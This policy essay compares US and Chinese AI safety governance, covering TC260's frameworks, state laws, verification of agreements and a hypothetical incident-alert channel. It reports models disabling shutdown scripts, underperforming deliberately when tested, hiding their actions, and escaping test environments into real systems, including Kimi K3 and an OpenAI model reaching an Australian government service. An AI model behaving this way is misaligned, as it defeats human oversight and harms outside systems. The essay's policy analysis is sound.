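TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. These documents contain most of what Chinese regulators have written about catastrophic risk, and none is binding. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes the first as helpful guidance. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's spokesman presented the third as recommendations.

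The first framework covered flaws in AI systems and dangers from their use, and already mentioned that AI might escape human control. The second, in 2025, added a scheme for grading risks by severity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

The third is much more specific. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might outrun human prediction and control. The list of risks includes models that gain access to systems without permission, deceive the people testing them or hide what they can do. A boxed passage gives cases:

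- A model that received a shutdown command changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Models trying to raise their scores broke out of the test environment and entered real outside systems.

The last case closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face. TC260 attributes the examples to industry reports without naming a company, but the best-known incidents of each kind involve American models. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, an appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for risky actions, and cancelling its credentials when it is retired.

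The same framework covers politics. TC260 warns that bad training data and attacks on models can lead to "illegal information", which under Chinese law includes political speech. OhmyNews lists other entries with no counterpart in American documents, including threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". Another appendix, on trustworthy AI, includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

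TC260 also classifies export controls as a safety risk. Its entry on supply chains warns that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and unilateral measures to cut off chips, software and tools. A factory that cannot get a replacement part has a reliability problem, but the entry also presents Beijing's main complaint against Washington as a technical hazard, alongside faulty code.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That is a fair description of the content rules but a poor one of the passages on shutdown and deception, since a model that disables its shutdown script is dangerous under any government.

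### How seriously officials take the newer dangers

TC260 calls innovation the first priority in the opening principle of its 2026 framework. The framework advises developers to check safety during training, but Zhao points out that it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to watch a model in development.

Official Chinese bodies also disagree about how urgent the dangers are. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that highly general AI could escape control but ranked the danger as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A guest on ChinaTalk said in 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

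In May, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The events of that summer seem to have increased official concern somewhat. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

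The people who write the standards represent both kinds of concern. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and has asked it to anticipate frontier risks and to explore having countries recognise each other's test results. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, one vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Zhou could be a useful counterpart for American scientists, but they could not easily share a method with the group without the police also getting it.

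### What American rules cover

The United States has no federal law comparable to the Interim Measures. The voluntary hacking tests under Trump's June 2026 order do not cover bias or false information. Asia Society's analysts warn that a process focused on hacking could overlook biological risks and autonomous behaviour. Because the tests are classified, American officials could not easily tell Beijing what level of AI ability worries them.

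The US government can also act more forcefully. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, fearing that adversaries would bypass its safeguards, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

US states have gone further in their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls.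 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, from 2028.

California's list of dangers is very close to the technical half of TC260's, but California's is law, while most of TC260's is advice. Bessent and other federal negotiators cannot offer the state laws to Beijing because federal officials do not administer them.

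American AI policy is also political. The Trump administration has dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing centre, and in its 2025 AI Action Plan it told NIST to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its risk guidance. Trump also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". Unlike China's content rules, which govern what the public can read, that order applies to government purchases.

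Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts think their country has a fairly complete AI governance system and ask why the United States, which has no basic federal framework, should lead the discussion. They have a point about enforcement, but China's system is most complete where the Communist Party's interests are strongest, and it has no binding equivalent of California's rules on catastrophic risk.

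### Comparing 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how far the two countries agree. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled each of 430 passages by the danger or method of governance it discussed. Two of them independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, then resolved differences between their ratings by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if nearly all the material agreed and "weak" if most of it suggested different understandings or emphases.

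| Overlap | Dangers | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, scientists and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
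| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agree most on ordinary product quality, which needs little diplomacy between presidents. The dangers on the agenda of the official talks come under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate. Both countries worried about chemical and biological weapons, but in different ways. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked institute, tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with the internet alone.

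That difference would matter if the two governments exchanged test results. A model that refuses to print the recipe for a toxin would pass a content test, but it would fail the American test if it helped a user fix a series of failed laboratory steps.

Some of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch. Biden's AI order, which Trump has revoked, was especially prominent among them. In 2024, American documents discussed self-replication and the evasion of human control far more often than Chinese ones did. TC260 has since devoted several pages to such behaviour, while the US government has lost interest in bias. Repeating the comparison today would probably show more agreement on loss of control and less on discrimination. It would still only compare statements, which can become more alike without any change in what companies do.

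### What Chinese laboratories do

Few Chinese companies have published safety policies like those common among their American rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published policies by late 2025, and none is Chinese. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had signed the commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit that led to many of these policies. The lack of Chinese policies matters because new laws increasingly turn such policies into reporting duties, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes, and because a company without one has made no promise that a regulator or journalist could hold it to.

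The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluates models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattack, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes it considers unacceptable. In one set of experiments, its researchers found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was false. This result is useful to all developers, including American ones.

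CAICT has been less forthcoming. Its safety benchmark had covered models' desire for power and hostility to humans, but its early 2025 update reported only how often models invent facts, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

Independent tests show that Chinese models have generally had weaker safeguards. Concordia AI rates models on a risk index that rises with dangerous abilities and falls with good safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that scores for the GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell. Over one year the highest score rose by 38 per cent for biological risk and by 50 per cent for loss of control. According to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia reported in the monitor's May 2026 edition that safeguards against misuse were improving but work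 on loss of control had stagnated, and in its August edition that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested AI models that write code, and found that most lacked adequate protection against use in cyberattacks. In August 2026, The Standard reports, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 warned about this behaviour a month later, by which time a Chinese model had shown it too.

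As a precaution, Moonshot has since removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in October. The earlier model had scored 33 per cent, so most of the improvement remained. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a safety department. These steps are recent, and no regulation seems to have required them.

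Many leading Chinese developers publish no safety test results, so outsiders must still test the models themselves. Political control may hinder openness on some subjects more than on others. For example, a Chinese laboratory has published evidence that models deceive their users, but it could hardly publish a study of how often its own model misleads users about Tiananmen Square.

### What the negotiators would choose

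Kimmel's poll, in which the former negotiators expected progress only on nuclear risk and software repair, also gives an idea of which dangers officials could usefully discuss. When Kimmel combined the scores for feasibility and value, four of the twelve topics came out ahead:

- help from AI with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers specific to non-state actors
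- nuclear risk

Kimmel explains that the first three are threats that experts can discuss in technical terms, and that the two governments' interests generally align on them. The list leaves out software repair, although the negotiators thought it feasible. Kimmel notes that repairing software together would require close cooperation, and a list of unrepaired flaws can also be used to plan attacks.

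The poll measures opinions about what might work, and the negotiators presumably came mostly from the American side, so Chinese officials might rank the topics differently. But the result fits the documents, in which Beijing and Washington agree most closely about dangers from third parties.

### Where the meanings match

| Danger | Beijing | Washington | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | A human must decide | A human must decide | Yes |
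| Biological and chemical weapons | TC260 lists the danger; some tests treat it as forbidden content | Tests measure how much a model helps an attacker | Mostly |
| Terrorists and criminals | Fears their misuse of AI | Fears their misuse of AI | Yes on the acts, less on who counts |
| Loss of control | Detailed guidance; a mandatory standard for agents in preparation | No federal rule; state laws cover it | Increasingly |
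| Cyberattack | Fears American models | Fears Chinese hackers and models | On the methods, but each suspects the other |
| Political speech | Binding limits on AI services | No equivalent for the public | No |
| Chip supply | Calls export controls a safety risk | Treats them as protection | No |

The two governments' fears match most clearly on nuclear command, because both published the same commitment in Lima. On biological weapons, both want to prevent the same outcome, and their experts could reconcile the two kinds of test without settling any political question. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes McGuire, a critic of ambitious agreements with Beijing, as writing that a biological weapon made by a non-state actor with AI's help could be catastrophic for both countries.

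The overlap is incomplete even here. An official Chinese white paper on arms control drew attention to AI and dual-use chemicals, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, but did not mention other weapons that AI might help to make. The two governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. China blames violence in Xinjiang on the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that the United States removed from one of its terrorism lists in 2020. This disagreement would be a problem for an agreement to share the names of suspicious users, but not for one to stop anyone at all from getting a pathogen.

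Cooperation against cyberattacks is harder, although both governments worry about much the same techniques, because each would be asking for help from the government it blames for the danger. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to Chinese infrastructure. American officials have long accused China of breaking into American infrastructure.

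Kimmel would keep political speech out of the talks and advises Washington to develop its own countermeasures on that subject. American negotiators still have to watch the wording on other subjects, because "controllable" can mean that people can stop a machine or that no foreign company can cut off its supply of parts. Beijing could cite a general promise of "secure and controllable" AI against American chip controls as easily as against a runaway AI agent. Negotiators would be safer naming the acts they want to prevent, such as helping someone make a pathogen or copying a model to an outside server without permission.

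## Can an agreement be checked without giving technology away?

Even if negotiators agreed on a precise list of forbidden acts, each government would still need to detect the other's violations soon enough to respond. It would also want to avoid giving its rival useful technology through inspections and shared safety research. These goals can conflict, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating will probably see some secrets too.

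### How safety work can leak capability

Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and the rule ignores the gap in capability between the two countries. Sharing a technique that American companies already use gives China the whole 2 per cent, while sharing one that is new to both countries leaves the gap unchanged. Sheehan admits that learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning to build it. Where that makes an exchange too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss only their general approach to testing.

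Some technology leaks are hard to foresee. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and developers hope to use it to show that a system is safe. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), an essay from the American research organisation, notes that in a few cases this research has also inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. Such designs are most useful to developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese companies are because of export controls.

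The essay compares AI safety methods with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that destroyed both countries. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

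American officials were less willing to share the locks with Pakistan. They feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which would increase the danger overall. RAND sees a similar risk in AI. If American methods made Chinese models somewhat more reliable, the Chinese army might put them into systems where they could still fail and cause a crisis.

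The comparison is imperfect because a lock is a separate device that does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas many AI safety methods change the model itself. The closest equivalents in AI are probably measures outside the model, such as protecting its weights from theft or shutting down an agent that misbehaves.

American secrecy may also achieve little, since Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods themselves. RAND answers that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress speeds up sharply. That is a better reason to guard methods that improve a model than methods that only restrain it.

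### Which kinds of work carry the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint safety project could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They apply these questions to four kinds of work and judge two of those kinds easier for rivals to share.

| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
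|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a flaw in the tool and later uses it to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standard in its own favour | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses the cluster to build something harmful | More challenging |
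| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The tests reveal weaknesses, or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification research ranks well as an area for cooperation because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. A method for checking how much computing power a company used does not have to reveal what the company built. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, worked on this principle. Observers could use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance what the others would see. To address hidden flaws in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses.

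Evaluations vary more in how much they give away. Testing whether a model invents facts reveals little, but testing it for dangerous abilities requires getting its best possible performance, and the techniques for that also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction in. The risk of Bessent's offer to exchange best practices for testing therefore depends on what is exchanged. General procedures would count as protocols, while the tests themselves would belong in the riskier half of the table.

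The ranking is a judgement by researchers at mostly Western institutions, who did not measure any leaks. It dates from April 2025, before models became as good at finding software flaws as they are now, which if anything strengthens the caution about hacking tests. Chinese and Western researchers are already working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks.

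### How the checking would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, confirming that a country is using its declared AI chips as it says and that it has no large undeclared stock of them. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that small users can be left alone.

Most schemes start with a declaration of computing power, in which each government lists its large data centres, the chips in them and the work they do. Inspectors would need to compare this list with other evidence to detect violations. For example, if a data centre's declared work should keep 60 per cent of its chips busy, but its power meter readings suggest that 95 per cent are running, its owner would have to explain the difference.

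Undeclared chips are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes documenting every transfer along the supply chain and inspecting factories to confirm what they produce. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A list of data centres in China would leave out the rented capacity, and buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to declare them. The November chip rule may shrink the rented share, but it also gives Chinese companies more reason to hide the capacity they keep.

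Chips with the right security features could also help with monitoring by recording their work for confidential analysis. But each country would have to trust the chip's maker, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American one. Engineers from both sides could instead vet separate devices that read the data passing between chips or measure their electricity use. Baker and colleagues think some of these devices could be added to existing chips, but that a determined cheat could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

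Inspectors could also visit in person, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as a strong, established but invasive method. Video inspection is weaker and intrudes mainly while the cameras are being installed. American officials could also ask a buyer at short notice to return particular chips, which a buyer who had secretly resold them could not do. Using these methods to enforce export controls now would be practice for a wider agreement. But Beijing calls those controls a blockade, so it may see the inspectors as enforcers.

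The strictest proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors would continuously monitor the use of chips at declared sites and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors could not get enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off. The drafters point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. However, a trained model is harder to track than nuclear material because someone can copy it to another building in minutes.

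Shared testing has a different purpose, which is to find out whether a known model is dangerous. American and British government testers examined OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, but the United States and China have announced nothing similar. Testers would also have to confirm that the model they were testing was the one the company used.

| Proposal | What it could detect | What it exposes | Does it exist? |
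|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing power | Mismatches between claims and other evidence | The location and size of data centres | Not between the United States and China |
| Chip-based monitoring | Forbidden work on known chips | Possibly code, data and models, unless the analysis protects them | Some security features are common; most of the monitoring technology is unbuilt or untested |
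| Inspections | Missing, extra or misused chips | Hardware and security arrangements | Yes for some exported chips; not for AI agreements |
| Shared testing | Dangerous abilities in a known model | Test methods and the model's weaknesses | Between the United States and Britain |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret projects of any kind | Staff knowledge, and sources if a government reveals its evidence | Yes, with uncertain results |

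Baker and colleagues expect the methods in the last row to be ready soonest, because they need little new technology. But China's political system obstructs them more than the others. An engineer who reported a secret training run would need protection from the state that had ordered it. Foreign intelligence agencies do not need Beijing's permission, but they may be unable to show their evidence to anyone else.

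A badly chosen rule would not be useful even if every breach were caught. A company could obey a limit on computing power and still train a dangerous model. Monitoring large data centres would also miss a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a few machines. These methods therefore suit a limit on the pace of development better than a promise to keep dangerous biological knowledge from terrorists. Keeping that promise depends more on testing models before release.

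### When checking can replace trust

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how good the checking has to be. A government is deciding whether to sign an agreement, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses.

- *p* is the probability that its partner cheats.
- *d* is the probability that checking exposes the cheating in time to respond.
- *B* is the benefit if the partner complies.
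- *L* is the loss if the partner cheats and nobody finds out in time.
- *S* is the smaller loss if the cheating comes to light in time.

Signing pays when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss:

(1 − *p*)*B* > *p*[(1 − *d*)*L* + *dS*]

Suppose a government gains 10 (*B*) if the other side keeps the agreement, loses 40 (*L*) if the other side cheats and isn't caught in time, and loses 5 (*S*) if the cheating is caught in time. If the probability of cheating (*p*) is 0.3, the expected benefit of signing is 0.7 × 10, or 7. Without any checking, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40, or 12, so the government should refuse. If checking catches half of all cheating in time, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × (20 + 2.5), or 6.75. The expected benefit then slightly exceeds the loss, so the government should sign.

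| Chance of catching a cheat in time (*d*) | Signing pays if the chance of cheating (*p*) is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 54% |

Very good checking can stand in for trust, in that the government could sign even if it thought its partner slightly more likely to cheat than not. The formula understates the value of checking, because a partner who expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

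Whether an agreement is worth signing depends on how much harm cheating would do as well as how likely it is. If undetected cheating on a narrow promise about biological weapons would cause a loss of only 8, the promise is worth signing without any checking, because the expected loss is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If secretly breaking a limit on the pace of AI development could cause the other side a loss of 200, checking would have to succeed about 91 per cent of the time for the limit to be worth signing. David Sacks's objection that Washington "can't verify" is therefore strong against a limit on pace but weak against a narrow promise.

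Several weak checks can be strong in combination. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spying each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But in China the same security service could frighten whistleblowers and coach interviewees. If those two methods count as one, the chance drops to 51 per cent, barely above the 48 per cent needed in the example with a loss of 40.

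The calculation should also include the secrets that inspections expose. If inspections catch half of all cheating, signing is worth only 0.25 to the government, so exposing secrets worth 1 would leave it worse off than not signing. If they catch 90 per cent, signing is worth 4.45, and the government can reveal much more and still benefit. An intrusive inspection may therefore be better for the government than a discreet one if it catches more cheating.

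### An escaped agent, step by step

An exchange of warnings needs far less checking than a limit on pace, but it also has gaps. An American company testing an AI agent's hacking skills could leave the test network connected to the internet, and the agent could break into the control system of a water company in a Chinese city. In a milder case in June 2026, EconoTimes reports, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

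The American company might notice the escape first, or staff at the water company might see an intruder without knowing what it was. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that some of the hacking incidents of 2026 came to light only when the companies reported them. American companies have since signed an accord with the Trump administration, agreeing to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to announce controls to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Good controls might reveal the escape within hours. A report under California's law could take 15 days and would go to state officials, who have no part in the channel to Beijing.

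If the company immediately calls CAISI, the American testing centre, the staff there can judge how serious the escape is, but they cannot decide to warn Beijing. Neither government has publicly named the person who can. Reuters' sources, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), said that in mid-November the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. So Bessent would probably have to call He Lifeng, and neither of them could answer a technical question about the agent.

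The military telephone line would be slower because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest using civilian agencies instead. On the American side, the State Department could work with CAISI. The department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has exchanged notices with Moscow since the late 1980s. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration.

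Officials would also need to know whether the escape qualifies. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". An agent that is only reading files in the water company's network might not meet that test. Under the framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a developer's loss of control is enough to trigger an alert before anyone confirms harm, so the two definitions could give opposite answers about the same escape. Trump and Xi have not chosen between them. When a reporter in Shenzhen asked Trump what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

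If Washington does call, Elmgren and Koh recommend that it share technical facts but leave out attribution and intelligence. An official might say which model escaped, when it escaped, which internet addresses it is using and whether the company has shut it down. Beijing would mainly want to know whether the attack was deliberate. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche thinks it is unclear how either government could reassure the other about this. Washington could announce the exact minute the agent would stop, and Chinese engineers could watch the traffic end. That would be good evidence that the Americans controlled the agent, but it wouldn't show that the attack was accidental, because a government that had ordered an attack could also stop it on schedule.

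The Americans would also have to decide how much to reveal about the method of attack. Suppose the agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw. If the Americans describe the flaw, Chinese engineers can repair it, but Chinese hackers can use it against American companies that run the same software. If they keep quiet, the water company remains vulnerable to other intruders. Neither government has published a rule for this choice.

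The danger would be greater if the agent had entered a military network. Al-Sayed warns that such networks may be entangled with nuclear command systems, and that an attack on them could lead to nuclear escalation. Mistaking the attack for a deliberate one could then be disastrous within hours.

If an escape happened in China, Beijing might learn about it sooner than Washington would learn about one in the United States. In January 2025 RAND noted that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. But those rules would not make Chinese officials any more willing to admit the accident to Americans.

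The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is only a partial model, because its messages concern what the governments do with their own weapons. With AI, Washington would be passing on a company's account of its own mistake. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would include industry representatives, agree on definitions and review each incident afterwards.

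Practice in communicating would also help. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to, and Elmgren and Koh recommend regular exchanges about routine matters. Asia Society's analysts warned before the September summit that leaders' support without capable agencies would produce "a channel rather than a process". In the imagined case, a channel alone would let Bessent tell He Lifeng about the agent, but neither man would know what the other's government would do next.

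## What the dispute has done to international AI governance

The incident channel will link Washington with Beijing, but an escaped AI agent can enter a network in any country. An OpenAI model got into an Australian government service in June 2026, and Australia has no place in the channel. Governments outside it depend on wider institutions, such as the AI summits, the United Nations and the network of national testing institutes. The United States and China have each refused to sign texts in some of these bodies and have built groupings of their own. Distrust between them explains only part of this, because the Trump administration also opposes global AI regulation in general.

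### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there, warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China, all of them American allies or partners, agreed with AI companies on testing new models before release.

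The table shows what the two governments did at this and later summits, and at a separate series of conferences on military AI.

| Meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Took part, did not sign |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
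| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to define when a model's dangers become severe. China did not sign and does not seem to have explained why. The Biden administration signed, so the two governments were already diverging before Trump returned to office.

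In Paris, China was among about 60 countries that signed a statement dealing more with inclusion and the environment than with dangerous models. The United States refused, so the two countries had reversed their earlier positions. Britain also refused, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, objections that had little to do with who else was signing. Vance warned about authoritarian partners and attacked excessive regulation in the same speech. The attack on regulation fits the American refusal better, since the statement committed nobody to a partnership with China.

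The United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration alongside China, Russia and Iran, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This makes the summit the hardest case for the view that Washington stays away from international AI governance because authoritarian governments take part. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration by 21 February 2026. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon brought the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

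Washington could sign the declaration because it contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, repeated that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards" and towards spreading AI's benefits. The United States and China both signed, as they had at Bletchley, but this declaration contains no shared warning about AI. Switzerland is due to hold the next summit in 2027.

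### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the conferences on responsible military AI. The first, in The Hague, produced a general call to action that about 60 countries endorsed. The second, in Seoul, produced a more practical "Blueprint for Action", which 61 countries endorsed.

The Blueprint commits governments to human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. China declined the Blueprint in September 2024, but two months later Xi joined Biden in the Lima pledge, which covers the decision itself but not the steps that inform it. The Blueprint would also require a government to keep people in control of, for example, software that ranks possible incoming attacks for a commander. That may be why Beijing could accept the Lima pledge but not the Blueprint. It may equally have preferred to make such a promise directly to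 Washington, as one great power to another.

At A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, Reuters reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. That fairly explains how rivalry can wreck a military agreement, but not why the American position changed between Seoul and A Coruña while China's stayed the same. Biden's officials distrusted the Chinese army enough to impose chip controls, yet they endorsed the Blueprint and promoted their own political declaration on military AI.

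Nine months after the United States and China declined the text at A Coruña, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The other 83 countries at A Coruña have no written version of that agreement that they could use to hold either government to it.

### The United Nations

In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI at the UN General Assembly, and in July the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries with AI. The Assembly adopted both without a vote.

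In August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum open to every member state. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government, and neither covers military AI.

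China, which had called for the UN to have a central role, welcomed both. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of experts, with 117 countries in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the Associated Press. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

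The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, explained the vote by saying that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also said Washington would not hand authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. This is the clearest instance of an American official citing authoritarian government as a reason to oppose an AI institution. The reason is weak in this case because the panel, whose 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese, has no authority to make rules.

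The first reason would apply to any UN body, even one with few authoritarian members. The American vote against the panel did not stop it, but a report on frontier models will be less thorough if the US government, which tests most of them, does not take part.

### The network of testing institutes

Governments that agreed at Bletchley to test models later set up national AI safety institutes, and in November 2024 ten members launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The institutes compare test methods and run joint exercises so that test results mean the same thing in each country.

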